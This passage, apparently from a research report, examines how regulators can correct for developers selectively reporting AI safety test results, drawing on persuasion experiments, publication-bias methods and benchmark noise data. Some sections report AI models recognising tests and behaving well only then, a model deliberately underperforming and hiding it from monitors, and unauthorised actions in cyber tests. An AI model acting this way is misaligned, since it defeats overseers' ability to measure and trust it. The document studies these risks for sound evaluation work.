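### When the receiver knows the selection rule

Farina and colleagues told receivers the size of the pool but left them to work out how senders would choose. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), a smaller experiment, also studied receivers who knew the sender's rule. The figures here come from the 2019 working paper.

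A project consists of two bins, each equally likely to be red, worth 50 points, or blue, worth nothing. The sender picks one bin to open in front of the receiver, who then either accepts the project or keeps a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The sender picks blindly in one part of the experiment, but in the other it has secretly seen the colour of one bin. A sender that wants acceptance should open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue, and the human senders did this 84% of the time.

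If a blindly chosen bin is red, the project is worth 75 points on average. If the sender followed the selection rule, the average for a red bin is only 66.7, so a receiver with a sure payment of 70 should switch from accepting to refusing. If the bin is blue, the project is worth an average of 25 points after a blind choice and 0 after a selected one, so a receiver with a sure payment of 10 should also switch.

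Each version had 18 receivers. With human senders, acceptance after a red bin fell only from 51% to 46% when the sure payment was 70, and acceptance after a blue bin fell from 60% to 43% when the sure payment was 10. With a computer that always followed the rule, acceptance fell from 65% to 46% after a red bin and from 88% to 37% after a blue bin. Only the drops with the computer were statistically significant. Degan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the sender's strategy may explain some of the difference, alongside naivety.

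Receivers who faced human senders had better reason to accept the project. Those senders broke the rule 16% of the time, so by the working paper's formula the project was worth about 12 points on average after a blue bin, and accepting it over a sure 10 was right. After a red bin it was worth 68.7, so accepting it over a sure 70 lost only 1.3 points on average. The theoretical prediction assumes that senders never deviate, so a receiver who follows it too strictly will over-correct.

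Senders also benefited from receivers' reluctance to refuse. When the sure payment was 70, inside information would have left a sender facing perfectly rational receivers worse off, because those receivers would no longer have accepted even after seeing a red bin. For the human senders, it instead raised the expected acceptance rate from 29% to 34%. The receivers' average payoff fell by about 1.6 points at that payment, but at the lower payments of 10 and 40 they gained from the selection, as theory predicts.

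### Silence

People also draw too weak a conclusion when a sender reveals nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders decided whether to reveal a number that receivers then tried to guess. If unraveling held, every sender except those with the worst number would reveal it. In the experiment, senders withheld bad numbers, and this was in their interest because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence.

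Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, used a similar game with numbers from 1 to 5. Senders who had a 1 or a 2 revealed it only 16.5% of the time, while senders overall revealed 57% of their numbers. Almost four in five of the hidden numbers were therefore a 1 or a 2. Yet when a number was hidden, receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers.

Farina and Leccese then gave each sender two numbers, expecting that receivers who saw only one would be suspicious about the other. Senders expected this too, and they revealed a 1 or a 2 twice as often, 33.4% of the time. The receivers' guesses hardly changed. Receivers therefore saw more of the bad numbers only because senders overestimated their scepticism, and this seems unlikely to last once senders learn that.

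Experience seems to help receivers make the correction. Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked scepticism when they got no repeated feedback, and Farina and Leccese report that the problem tended to disappear in the version where subjects learned the outcome of each round. In many versions of the urn experiment, receivers also grew more sceptical as the session went on. But senders grew more selective, and after 15 rounds of full feedback receivers made only about two-thirds of the correction.

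### Warnings about an adviser's interests

In many professions, the standard remedy for a biased source is to disclose the bias. Someone who receives such a disclosure is the closest everyday equivalent of a regulator that knows which way a developer leans. Several experiments have tested whether disclosure works.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. In one version, the estimator learned from a note in large type under the suggestion that the adviser's pay rose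 with the estimate.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | $2.20 | $3.56 | $5.00 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led biased advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4, and estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to cancel the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

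The result is less clear for the estimators. The jars held $18.16 on average, and both groups tended to underestimate them, so the inflated advice happened to bring the average estimate almost exactly to the true value. The warned estimators were less accurate because their estimates were more scattered. They knew the advice was too high but had little basis for judging by how much, so they subtracted different amounts.

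Cain ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses, which participants could judge better. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 when this incentive was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was. In 2019 Sunita Sah published a direct replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and the advisers again gave more biased advice under disclosure. But she found little or no sign that disclosure made the people receiving the advice discount it more or judge less accurately.

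In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, recipients could punish them, or professional norms required them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that the advisers often knew the narrow range in which the truth lay, so biased advice was plainly a lie that recipients or the experimental system could identify. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is serious for safety evaluations, because a developer that sends the best of ten genuine runs has told no lie that anyone could catch.

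The escalation in the coin experiment applies less well to safety evaluations. The advisers could report any number they liked, as in cheap-talk models, but a developer that already reports its highest real score can exaggerate further only by doing more runs or choosing easier tests.

Disclosure can also make biased advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. In four other experiments, Sah and colleagues found that people worried that rejecting the advice would look like accusing the adviser of bias. According to Cain and Banker, the effect weakens when people can decide out of the adviser's sight. A regulator that works closely with a few developers may be more exposed to this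 pressure than one that reads their reports at a distance.

### Inverting a publication rule

Statisticians face the same problem when they read published research, because journals and authors prefer some results to others. In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019), Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy showed how to calculate the correction when the rule for publishing results is known.

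Let p(x) be the probability that a study with result x gets published, and f(x | θ) the distribution of results when the true value is θ. Published results then follow a distribution proportional to

p(x) f(x | θ).

The corrected estimate is the value of θ for which the published result would be the median of this distribution of published results.

Suppose many outside testers each run a safety test once, with the usual 4-point noise, and publish every score of 90 or more but only one in ten of the lower scores. The corrected estimate is 89.1 for a published 92 and 95.6 for a published 96. The 96 changes less because a model whose scores centre on 96 would rarely score below 90. The correction is larger when testers publish fewer of their lower scores. The 92 would become 91.0 if they published half of them and 87.7 if they published none.

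The 92 alone isn't enough to identify which of these rules produced it, so Andrews and Kasy estimate the rule from many studies, in one of two ways. If other researchers have repeated a set of published studies and reported every outcome, they compare the originals with the repeats to see which results were missing from the first set. Otherwise, they compare studies of different precision. If precision is unrelated to the true effects, the results of the imprecise studies should follow the same pattern as those of the precise ones but be more spread out, and gaps in that pattern show where results went unpublished. For laboratory experiments in economics and psychology, they estimated that statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

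Their main model also assumes that the chance of publication depends only on the result, which isn't true when a developer picks its best run. A run scoring 92 is far more likely to be the best of ten if the true safety is 86 than if it is 92, so the selection also depends on the true safety, which the regulator is trying to estimate. The regulator can still do the calculation by replacing p(x) with the probability that a run scoring x is the best, given the true safety, but it then needs to know the number of runs.

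### How corrected estimates have fared

Researchers can check such corrections when somebody later measures the same effect without selection. Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Preregistered Multiple-Laboratory Replication Projects*, found 15 psychology topics where this was possible. For each topic, a meta-analysis had combined the published studies, and several laboratories had separately repeated an experiment under a plan registered in advance.

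Effects in the meta-analyses were on average almost three times as large as in the replications, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 15 cases. Kvarven and colleagues applied three standard corrections for publication bias, but none substantively improved the results.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well the corrections work, because a meta-analysis combines many versions of an experiment and the replications may have repeated a version with an unusually small effect. But the corrections left most of the distortion in place even though each used a collection of studies whose differing precision could reveal the selection. A regulator with one score has no such collection. The corrections also have to assume a particular form of selection, such as a lower chance of publication for insignificant results. That assumption may not capture how results change when researchers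 choose among several analyses of the same data.

Antidepressants offer a cleaner comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the results of trials that companies ran to get their drugs approved, whether or not a journal published them. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's records on 74 trials of 12 drugs with the medical literature. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as the FDA had judged them. A doctor reading the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

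The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's full set, so the published figure was about 32% too high. A reader who knew this could have corrected the average and still been wrong about particular drugs, because the exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. Dividing every published figure by 1.32 would have made the first drug look 16% worse than it was and the second 28% better.

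The correction also goes out of date. Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had published all 15 positive trials and accurately reported 7 of the other 15, a much better record than before. The published benefit was now 0.29 and the FDA's figure 0.24, so the gap had shrunk from 0.10 to 0.05. A reader who still subtracted 0.10 would have estimated the newer drugs' benefit at 0.19, no closer to the FDA's figure than the uncorrected 0.29.

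### Regulators compared with students

A safety regulator has some advantages over the people in these experiments. It can take weeks over a decision and employ statisticians. If it knows that a developer sent the best of ten runs with normal noise, it can look up the 6.15-point correction instead of guessing. The naivety that Farina and colleagues found should matter much less to an agency that corrects by formula.

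Expertise alone is weaker protection. Cain's dissertation describes a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale, in which changing a house's listing price had a large effect on the valuations of professional estate agents, who are supposed to judge a house by its features and recent sales. Cain and Don Moore also tested whether a warning protects people from a misleading number. They gave 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low for quantities such as the population of the United States, and told some of the students that the figures came from someone who wanted a high or a low answer. The warnings did not significantly change how far the figures pulled the students' answers. An official who sees the 92 before doing any calculation may find it hard to ignore, particularly where the formula leaves room for judgement.

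Regulators also get less feedback than the students did. The students learned the truth after every round and saw all the letters the sender had held back. A regulator may wait years to find out how safe a model was, or never find out, and it decides on few models in that time.

The regulator can create some of this feedback itself by comparing original results with repeats, as Andrews and Kasy do. Suppose it ran each developer's test once more on 20 models, and every developer had reported the best of ten runs. The average difference between the reported scores and the new ones would estimate the selection shift to within about one point, and the regulator would not need to know the number of runs or how the noise was distributed. If some developers had chosen from a hundred runs and others had run the test once, the average would still be right for the group but, as with the antidepressants,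 wrong for most of its members.

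## How far AI safety evaluations fit the model

A regulator that can't rerun every developer's tests needs another source for the inputs to its correction: the size and shape of the noise, the number of runs the developer did, and the direction of the developer's bias. Researchers have measured the noise in several AI evaluations but know less about the other inputs. Some of the largest errors in these tests also don't come from the developer's choice of run.

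### How much scores vary between runs

Like the developer in the running example, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus repeated an entire test ten times in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). The test was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that measures capability rather than safety. They tried three models, each with two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps) and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Across the twelve set-ups, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst runs in a set-up ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

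Half of the set-ups used a temperature of zero, which in theory removes chance, but their scores varied at least as much as those of the others. Rounding on the hardware and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and one changed word can lead the model to take different steps afterwards. In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (word fragments), but it then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run fixed the bug.

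The safety tests that researchers have repeated are mostly shorter, and their scores vary more. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports three runs of the same 60 attack cases against an AI agent. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which is close to the 4 points assumed in the running example. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), three runs of the same 50 requests against one agent gave an average attack success rate of 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 7.1 points across six combinations of model and setting. The variation came from the AI-driven attacker, whose wording changed each time. The gaps between the scores imply that each of these repeated runs had only six or ten tasks.

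Much of the difference between these figures comes from the number of items. Suppose a test has N items, each scored pass or fail, and chance affects each item separately. If the model's average score is p, the standard deviation between runs is at most

√(p(1 − p)/N).

It reaches this ceiling when every item is equally uncertain and falls below it when the model nearly always passes some items and nearly always fails others.

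| Test | Items per run | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 500 | 10 | 16–64% | 0.7–1.8 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Attack cases against an agent | 60 | 3 | 43.9% | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Requests to a science agent | 50 | 3 | 35.3% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Social engineering | 6 or 10 | 3 | 11–53% | 0–11.5 | 10.7–19.9 |

The regulator can estimate the ceiling from a single report, using only the score and the number of items. This gives a rough upper limit on the noise, and therefore on the correction for any given number of runs, even if the developer never discloses how much its scores vary.

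The science agent's scores varied nearly twice as much as the ceiling allows. This may be an accident, since with only three runs such a spread would occur by chance about one time in forty. If it isn't, something changed between runs that affected many requests at once, and the length of the test doesn't predict the noise well.

A model's overall refusal rate can be stable even when its responses to individual prompts are not. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got responses that changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. At the highest temperature, the least stable model was Llama 3.1 8B, which changed category on 23.6% of prompts across the five seeds. But changes in opposite directions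 mostly cancel out in the overall rate. If chance affects each prompt independently, Larsen's figures imply that this model's refusal rate over all 876 prompts would have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point between runs.

### Totals, near-perfect scores and single transcripts

A total over many items should roughly follow a normal distribution, whatever the distribution on each item. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for their twelve set-ups and found no significant departure from normal in eleven. They point out that a test on ten runs would detect only large departures.

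Their data show some sign of a longer tail on the low side. Across nine of the set-ups, the lowest of the ten runs was on average 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, while the highest was 1.4 above it. Such a tail would make the corrected lowest run of a dangerous-capability test less reliable, but the evidence is weak and comes from one benchmark.

The bell curve fails for scores close to 0% or 100%, where many safety scores now lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the developer's tests of these models, reports that the five Claude models it compares gave harmless responses to between 99.9% and 100% of single harmful requests about child safety.

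Suppose a test has 500 prompts, and one model fails on 0.5% of them on average and another on 0.1%. The safer model is about 7 times as likely to complete a random run without any failures. If each developer has ten runs to choose from, the less safe model produces at least one perfect run 57% of the time and the safer one almost always does, so the safer model is less than twice as likely to have a perfect score to report. The same loss of information occurs with pass-or-fail tests.

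A single transcript is strictly a pass-or-fail result. One of Larsen's prompts, a request for harmful instructions, drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers in 20 attempts. A developer who ran that prompt ten times would have at least one refusal to show about 80% of the time.

### The correction with measured noise

The attack cases in *SkillSafetyBench* provide a worked example with real noise. A low score is favourable here, so a biased developer with ten runs reports its lowest score. With a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the regulator should add 1.54 × 3.8, or 5.8 points, to the reported score. If the developer reports that 23 of the 60 attacks succeeded (38.3%), the corrected figure is 44.2%. The typical remaining error is 0.586 × 3.8, or 2.2 points.

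The standard deviation is uncertain because it comes from only three runs. Its 95% confidence interval starts at 2.0 points and extends far above the ceiling of 6.4, so the ceiling is the more useful upper limit. The right addition could therefore be anywhere between 3 and 10 points. For this test, not knowing the size of the noise could add more error to the regulator's estimate than the scatter that remains after a correct adjustment.

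The software-repair data can be used to check the correction against ten real runs. The model DeepSWE-preview, run with the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and its best run scored 37.0%. Subtracting 2.3 points from that best score gives 34.7%, which is 0.3 points from the average of all ten. Across the same nine set-ups as before, the best run exceeded the ten-run average by a mean of 2.0 points, and the corrected best run missed it by 0.3. This check somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the standard deviation comes from the same runs as the score, and a regulator would have to get it from somewhere else.

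The calculation assumes that the developer picks a complete run. If it can pick the best attempt at each task, the distortion is far larger. The best of five complete runs by DeepSWE-preview would score about 36.1% on average. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score is 52.9% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts solves it, and 15.5% if all five must succeed. Both measures are legitimate when the tester labels them. If the 52.9% were reported without a label, a regulator that knew there were five attempts and subtracted 1.7 points, the correction for picking the best complete run, would still have an estimate about 17 points too high.

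Safety researchers often select results that make a model look worse, by counting an attack as successful if any of many attempts works. This can also mislead when an AI model grades the answers, because each extra attempt is another chance for the grader to wrongly flag an answer as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which best-of-N, an attack that simply samples many answers, appeared to be the strongest attack but had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for these errors.

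### What developers disclose about their runs

System cards contain some of the information a regulator needs to make the correction. Anthropic's card describes a test in which an automated attacker tries to get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic writes that it standardised on eight runs per model. It removed two tasks that no longer worked in its new test environment, added seven others, upgraded the grader, and reran the test on three earlier models as well as the new one. For two of its biology tests, it reports the average over all trials, with confidence intervals. If a developer actually averages all its runs, the regulator has no selection shift to subtract.

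Anthropic also discloses tests that it has replaced or intends to drop. It replaced its test of influence operations with a broader one. It plans to stop using a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening, because it doubts that the results are very informative about real biological risk, but it still published the latest result. For the Virology Capabilities Test, it gives scores from both the old and the new version of the software. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). These differences are small, and Anthropic doesn't regard them as meaningful, but a developer that could choose between the versions without disclosing it could also choose which model scored higher.

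The card is less precise about intermediate versions of the model. Anthropic says that it generally evaluates "multiple" snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend. A regulator would need the number of snapshots to make the correction. Unless otherwise noted, the reported scores come from the final snapshots, which limits Anthropic's choice of results if it settled on those snapshots before it saw the scores.

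Some researchers publish more detail. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs each combination of task and software set-up four times and reports how many combinations failed zero, one, two, three or four times. But a regulator reading any of these documents still has to trust that the developer has listed every run.

### Twenty-seven private versions

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns rankings of capability, not safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rate the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site, but only the version they chose appeared on the public leaderboard. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested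 between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for vision models.

Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the site's operator has its own reputation to protect. The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores, because the best of twenty is higher on average than the best of ten. The operator, now called Arena, replied that the simulation's results depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

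That figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched models, a model's rating on this scale has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high, a little more than Arena's estimate. The gain is larger with fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The highest-rated of 27 identical copies would therefore be rated about 20 points too high.

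Arena objected that the two ratings differed by no more than the expected statistical noise. This is true, but a developer exploits that noise when it publishes the best of several scores, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

Arena's stronger argument is that testing several versions helps developers find their best model. When versions differ in quality, the highest-rated one is probably better than the rest, though noise probably raised its rating too. If the true quality of 27 versions has a standard deviation of 10 points, and noise in the ratings has the same standard deviation, the top version will rate about 28 points above the average version, and half of that gap will be a real difference in quality. A regulator that subtracted all 28 points would underrate the released model by 14. The same applies when a developer picks the training snapshot with the best safety score.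 To correct that score, the regulator needs to know how much the snapshots differ in safety as well as how noisy the test is.

The operator first defended its policy by saying it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison wrote that this reply missed the paper's point. A developer that releases whichever version scored highest complies with the policy and still benefits from selection. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, continued to allow multiple private versions. It added that if a developer tests more than ten at once, the published score will be labeled "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes come after the selection, so they are unbiased. But if the rating also includes 3,000 votes from before the release, 2,000 fresh ones remove only two-fifths of the distortion.

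There appears to be no documented case of a developer running a safety test many times and publishing only the best result, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Singh and colleagues could count private versions because they answered questions on a public website. Anthropic says it runs most of its evaluations in-house, where outsiders have no similar way to count runs.

### Which way developers lean

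A developer gains from a good safety score. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe how scores influence which models customers adopt and where investors put their money. In their computer simulation of this market, a developer's published score is always the highest it has achieved so far, which is the same selection rule as sending the best run. The rule is an assumption meant to imitate how developers report in public, not a measurement of it.

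In the simulation, accidents discourage inflated scores because they bring bad press, which leads customers to look at competitors, and can prompt the regulator to step in. Real incidents have also had consequences for developers. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened its security after an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A developer may also have to pay damages if a model it described as safe causes harm.

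Developers do publish unfavourable results. Anthropic reported that without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product gives the model), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five Claude models it compared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. According to a summary of the model's system card by MindStudio, a software company, Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 simulated cybersecurity runs, and in 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration.

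These disclosures show that developers don't hide everything, but there could still be a preference gap between the developer and the regulator. Even a small gap can produce a large selection shift, so the developer would send a typical run only if concerns about liability and reputation offset almost all of its commercial incentive to send a more favorable one.

For dangerous capabilities, even the direction of the gap can be unclear. A high score on a hacking test worries a regulator but may impress customers who want a capable model. OpenAI announced the Critical rating in the same passage where it called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A regulator that doesn't know whether the developer preferred a high or low score can't tell whether to subtract points or add them.

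### Errors that every run shares

The model treats each run as true safety plus its own independent noise. In practice, runs of the same test also share errors, for instance from a lenient grader or badly worded questions. A more realistic version is

score = θ + shared error + noise,

where the shared error is the same in all ten runs. Choosing the best run has no effect on it, and the correction doesn't remove it.

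Grading alone can produce a large shared error. Larsen had two AI judges label the same 35,005 responses from two models. One judge counted 87.0% of them as refusals and the other 80.4%. A developer that used the more generous judge for every run would gain 6.6 points, more than it would gain in the running example by choosing the best of ten runs. A judge's random mistakes, by contrast, are part of the ordinary noise. Given five identical responses to the same prompt, Larsen's second judge labeled them inconsistently for 9 of 154 such prompts with one model and 1 of 643 with another.

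Shared errors also limit what the regulator would gain from seeing every run. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has the usual 4. The regulator's typical error would be 5.5 points if it saw only the best of ten runs and corrected for the selection properly, and 5.2 if it averaged all ten. Without a shared error, the figures would be 2.3 and 1.3. The regulator could also mistake shared error for noise. If it estimated the noise by comparing results from different laboratories, each with its own grader, it would find a standard deviation of 6.4 points and subtract 9.9 points from the best score instead of 6.15.

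An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would cause a shared error that repeating the tests could not reveal. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. They consider a model that has a 50% chance of being misaligned and passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model would misbehave on a random 1% of tests, the chance that this one is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model can recognise every test and behave well on it, the 1,000 passes are no evidence of alignment, and the chance remains 50%.

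### Tests run with little effort

A developer can also change the score of every run by how it sets up the test. On a dangerous-capability test, it might give the model poor tools, little time or a clumsy prompt. All ten runs then score low, and the developer can publish all of them without revealing that the setup lowered the scores.

The choice of set-up affects scores much more than the choice of run. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisation ARC Prize, which found that Astra scored 63% on its capability test ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of connecting software and 99% with another. By comparison, choosing the best of ten software-repair runs typically raised the score by about 2 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of six models with four scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, averaged over several benchmarks, ranged from 6.1 points for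 Gemini 3 Pro to 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. A scaffold's effect depended on the model, so a regulator can't subtract a standard amount for each scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds to judge the model itself, because on some benchmarks the scaffold can change which models look best.

A developer that only selects which run to report can't go below its lowest score, but one that puts little effort into the test can push the score down to zero. If the regulator added points to correct for this, the developer could make the test weaker still, so the problem starts to resemble cheap talk. The restraint on the developer is the chance that somebody else will test the model properly and get a much higher score.

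Weak results can be unintentional. Anthropic found that its models sometimes did badly on biology tests because they refused to answer, so for several of these tests it reported scores from an earlier snapshot trained without safeguards. A developer that wanted low scores could have tested the final version instead and still published only true numbers. The model may also underperform on purpose. MindStudio reports that when researchers asked Astra to do this and conceal it, monitoring systems rarely detected it.

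### Which model, and how many tests

Testing the snapshot without safeguards better measures what the network can do, but users will never have access to it. Tests of harmlessness have the opposite problem. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and on 0.5% with a near-final version of the prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website. Both figures are correct, but they describe different products. The regulator has to decide which product's safety it means by true safety before it can correct anything.

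The product can also change after the test. When Claude Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic responded largely by updating the system prompt on its website. Customers who train a model further can undo some of its safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that further training raised a model's harmfulness score in every case the researchers tried. The increase varied with the random seed, even between copies trained on the same data with the same settings. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was the one its developer offered to the public.

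Finally, developers usually report dozens of tests, whereas the model has one. The effect on the regulator depends on how the developer selects which results to report. Suppose there are 20 tests, each with 4 points of independent noise, and the developer runs the set ten times. If it picks the best run separately for each test, every score is 6.15 points too high on average, and so is the average of all 20. If it must pick one of the ten complete sets, good luck on some tests comes with bad luck on others, and the average of the best set is only about 1.4 points too high.

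## Reporting rules that recover what subtraction cannot

A regulator can reduce the distortion without estimating anything by making the developer pick one complete set of results instead of the best run on each test. Other reporting rules go further and recover information that even a correct subtraction cannot, but each can fail if the developer evades it.

The table compares several rules for the ten-run example with a single test, again with normal noise of 4 points.

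| What the regulator receives | Remaining variance | Typical error (points) | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run picked at random | 16 | 4.0 | A fair draw |
| The best of ten runs | 5.5 | 2.3 | Knowing the number of runs and the noise |
| The middle run of nine, after two opposed parties strike four each | 2.7 | 1.6 | Both parties seeing every run |
| The best three of ten runs | 2.6 | 1.6 | Knowing the number of runs and the noise |
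| The most typical of ten runs | 2.0 | 1.4 | The developer keeping a promise |
| The average of all ten runs | 1.6 | 1.3 | A complete record |

### Binding the developer to a selection rule

Suppose the developer could commit, before testing, to a selection rule that the regulator knows. The persuasion part of its expected loss is then Δ² under every rule, because the regulator always correctly anticipates the shift. The developer can reduce its loss only by reducing the imprecision of its report, V, and V is also the regulator's whole loss. This is Theorem 5 of Haghtalab and colleagues. The size of the disagreement doesn't affect the developer's choice, so a developer that wants 50 points more than the regulator would grant commits to the same rule as one that wants nothing extra.

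In the running example, the developer's expected loss falls from 30.5 to 27 and the regulator's from 5.5 to 2.

Theorem 6 identifies the best rule as sending the run closest to the developer's own estimate. Suppose the developer instead aims at a target δ points from its estimate, where the noise has density f(δ). With many runs, about 2n f(δ)t of them lie within t points of the target, and the average squared distance from the target to the nearest run is about

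1/(2n² f(δ)²).

The distance is smallest where runs are densest, which for a bell curve is the centre. Aiming one standard deviation from the centre multiplies this part of the loss by 2.7, and aiming two away multiplies it by about 55.

The theorem requires enough runs and noise that is symmetric, with a single peak and tails no thicker than exponential. Haghtalab and colleagues give an exception with three runs and noise spread evenly over a fixed range. In that case, the developer's best estimate is the midpoint between its highest and lowest scores, and the middle score is a poor guide to that midpoint. If one random run has a variance of 1, the middle run has a variance of 0.60 and the highest has 0.45, so a developer that had committed to a reporting rule would do better to report an extreme score.

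If the noise is normal and the regulator already knows the number of runs, a rule such as "report the first run" would be a mistake, even though it is easier to check. The first run leaves a variance of 16, and removing the developer's discretion discards what it knows about the other nine runs.

The larger difficulty is enforcement. If the regulator trusts the promise and subtracts nothing, a developer that secretly aims five points high cuts its expected loss from 27 to less than 4. The regulator sees one genuine score and can't tell whether it was the typical one. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that reputation can support a commitment, as when readers punish a newspaper they later catch slanting its coverage. For a safety test, somebody would have to inspect the logs. If the regulator inspects one log in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten times what the developer gains by cheating.

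Inspecting the log of one test also leaves other tests unchecked. Dai and colleagues were motivated by drug companies, which register some trials before approval and can run others afterwards. Their example is Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

### Registering every run

A registry can at least show the regulator how many runs there were. If the regulator had thought that one run and ten runs were equally likely, learning the number would cut its remaining variance from 1.26 to 0.67 on average, where one random run has a variance of 1.

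A regulator cannot verify a run count that the developer supplies after testing. A developer that ran the test a hundred times but reported ten runs would gain 3.9 points. The registry therefore has to record each run before it starts. It also has to collect the scores, because the count alone makes the subtraction accurate but leaves the regulator without nine of the ten results.

Drug regulators have tried reporting rules. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date. A rule that took effect in 2017 specified which trials the law covers. The FDA can fine sponsors who break the law more than $10,000 a day for each trial involved.

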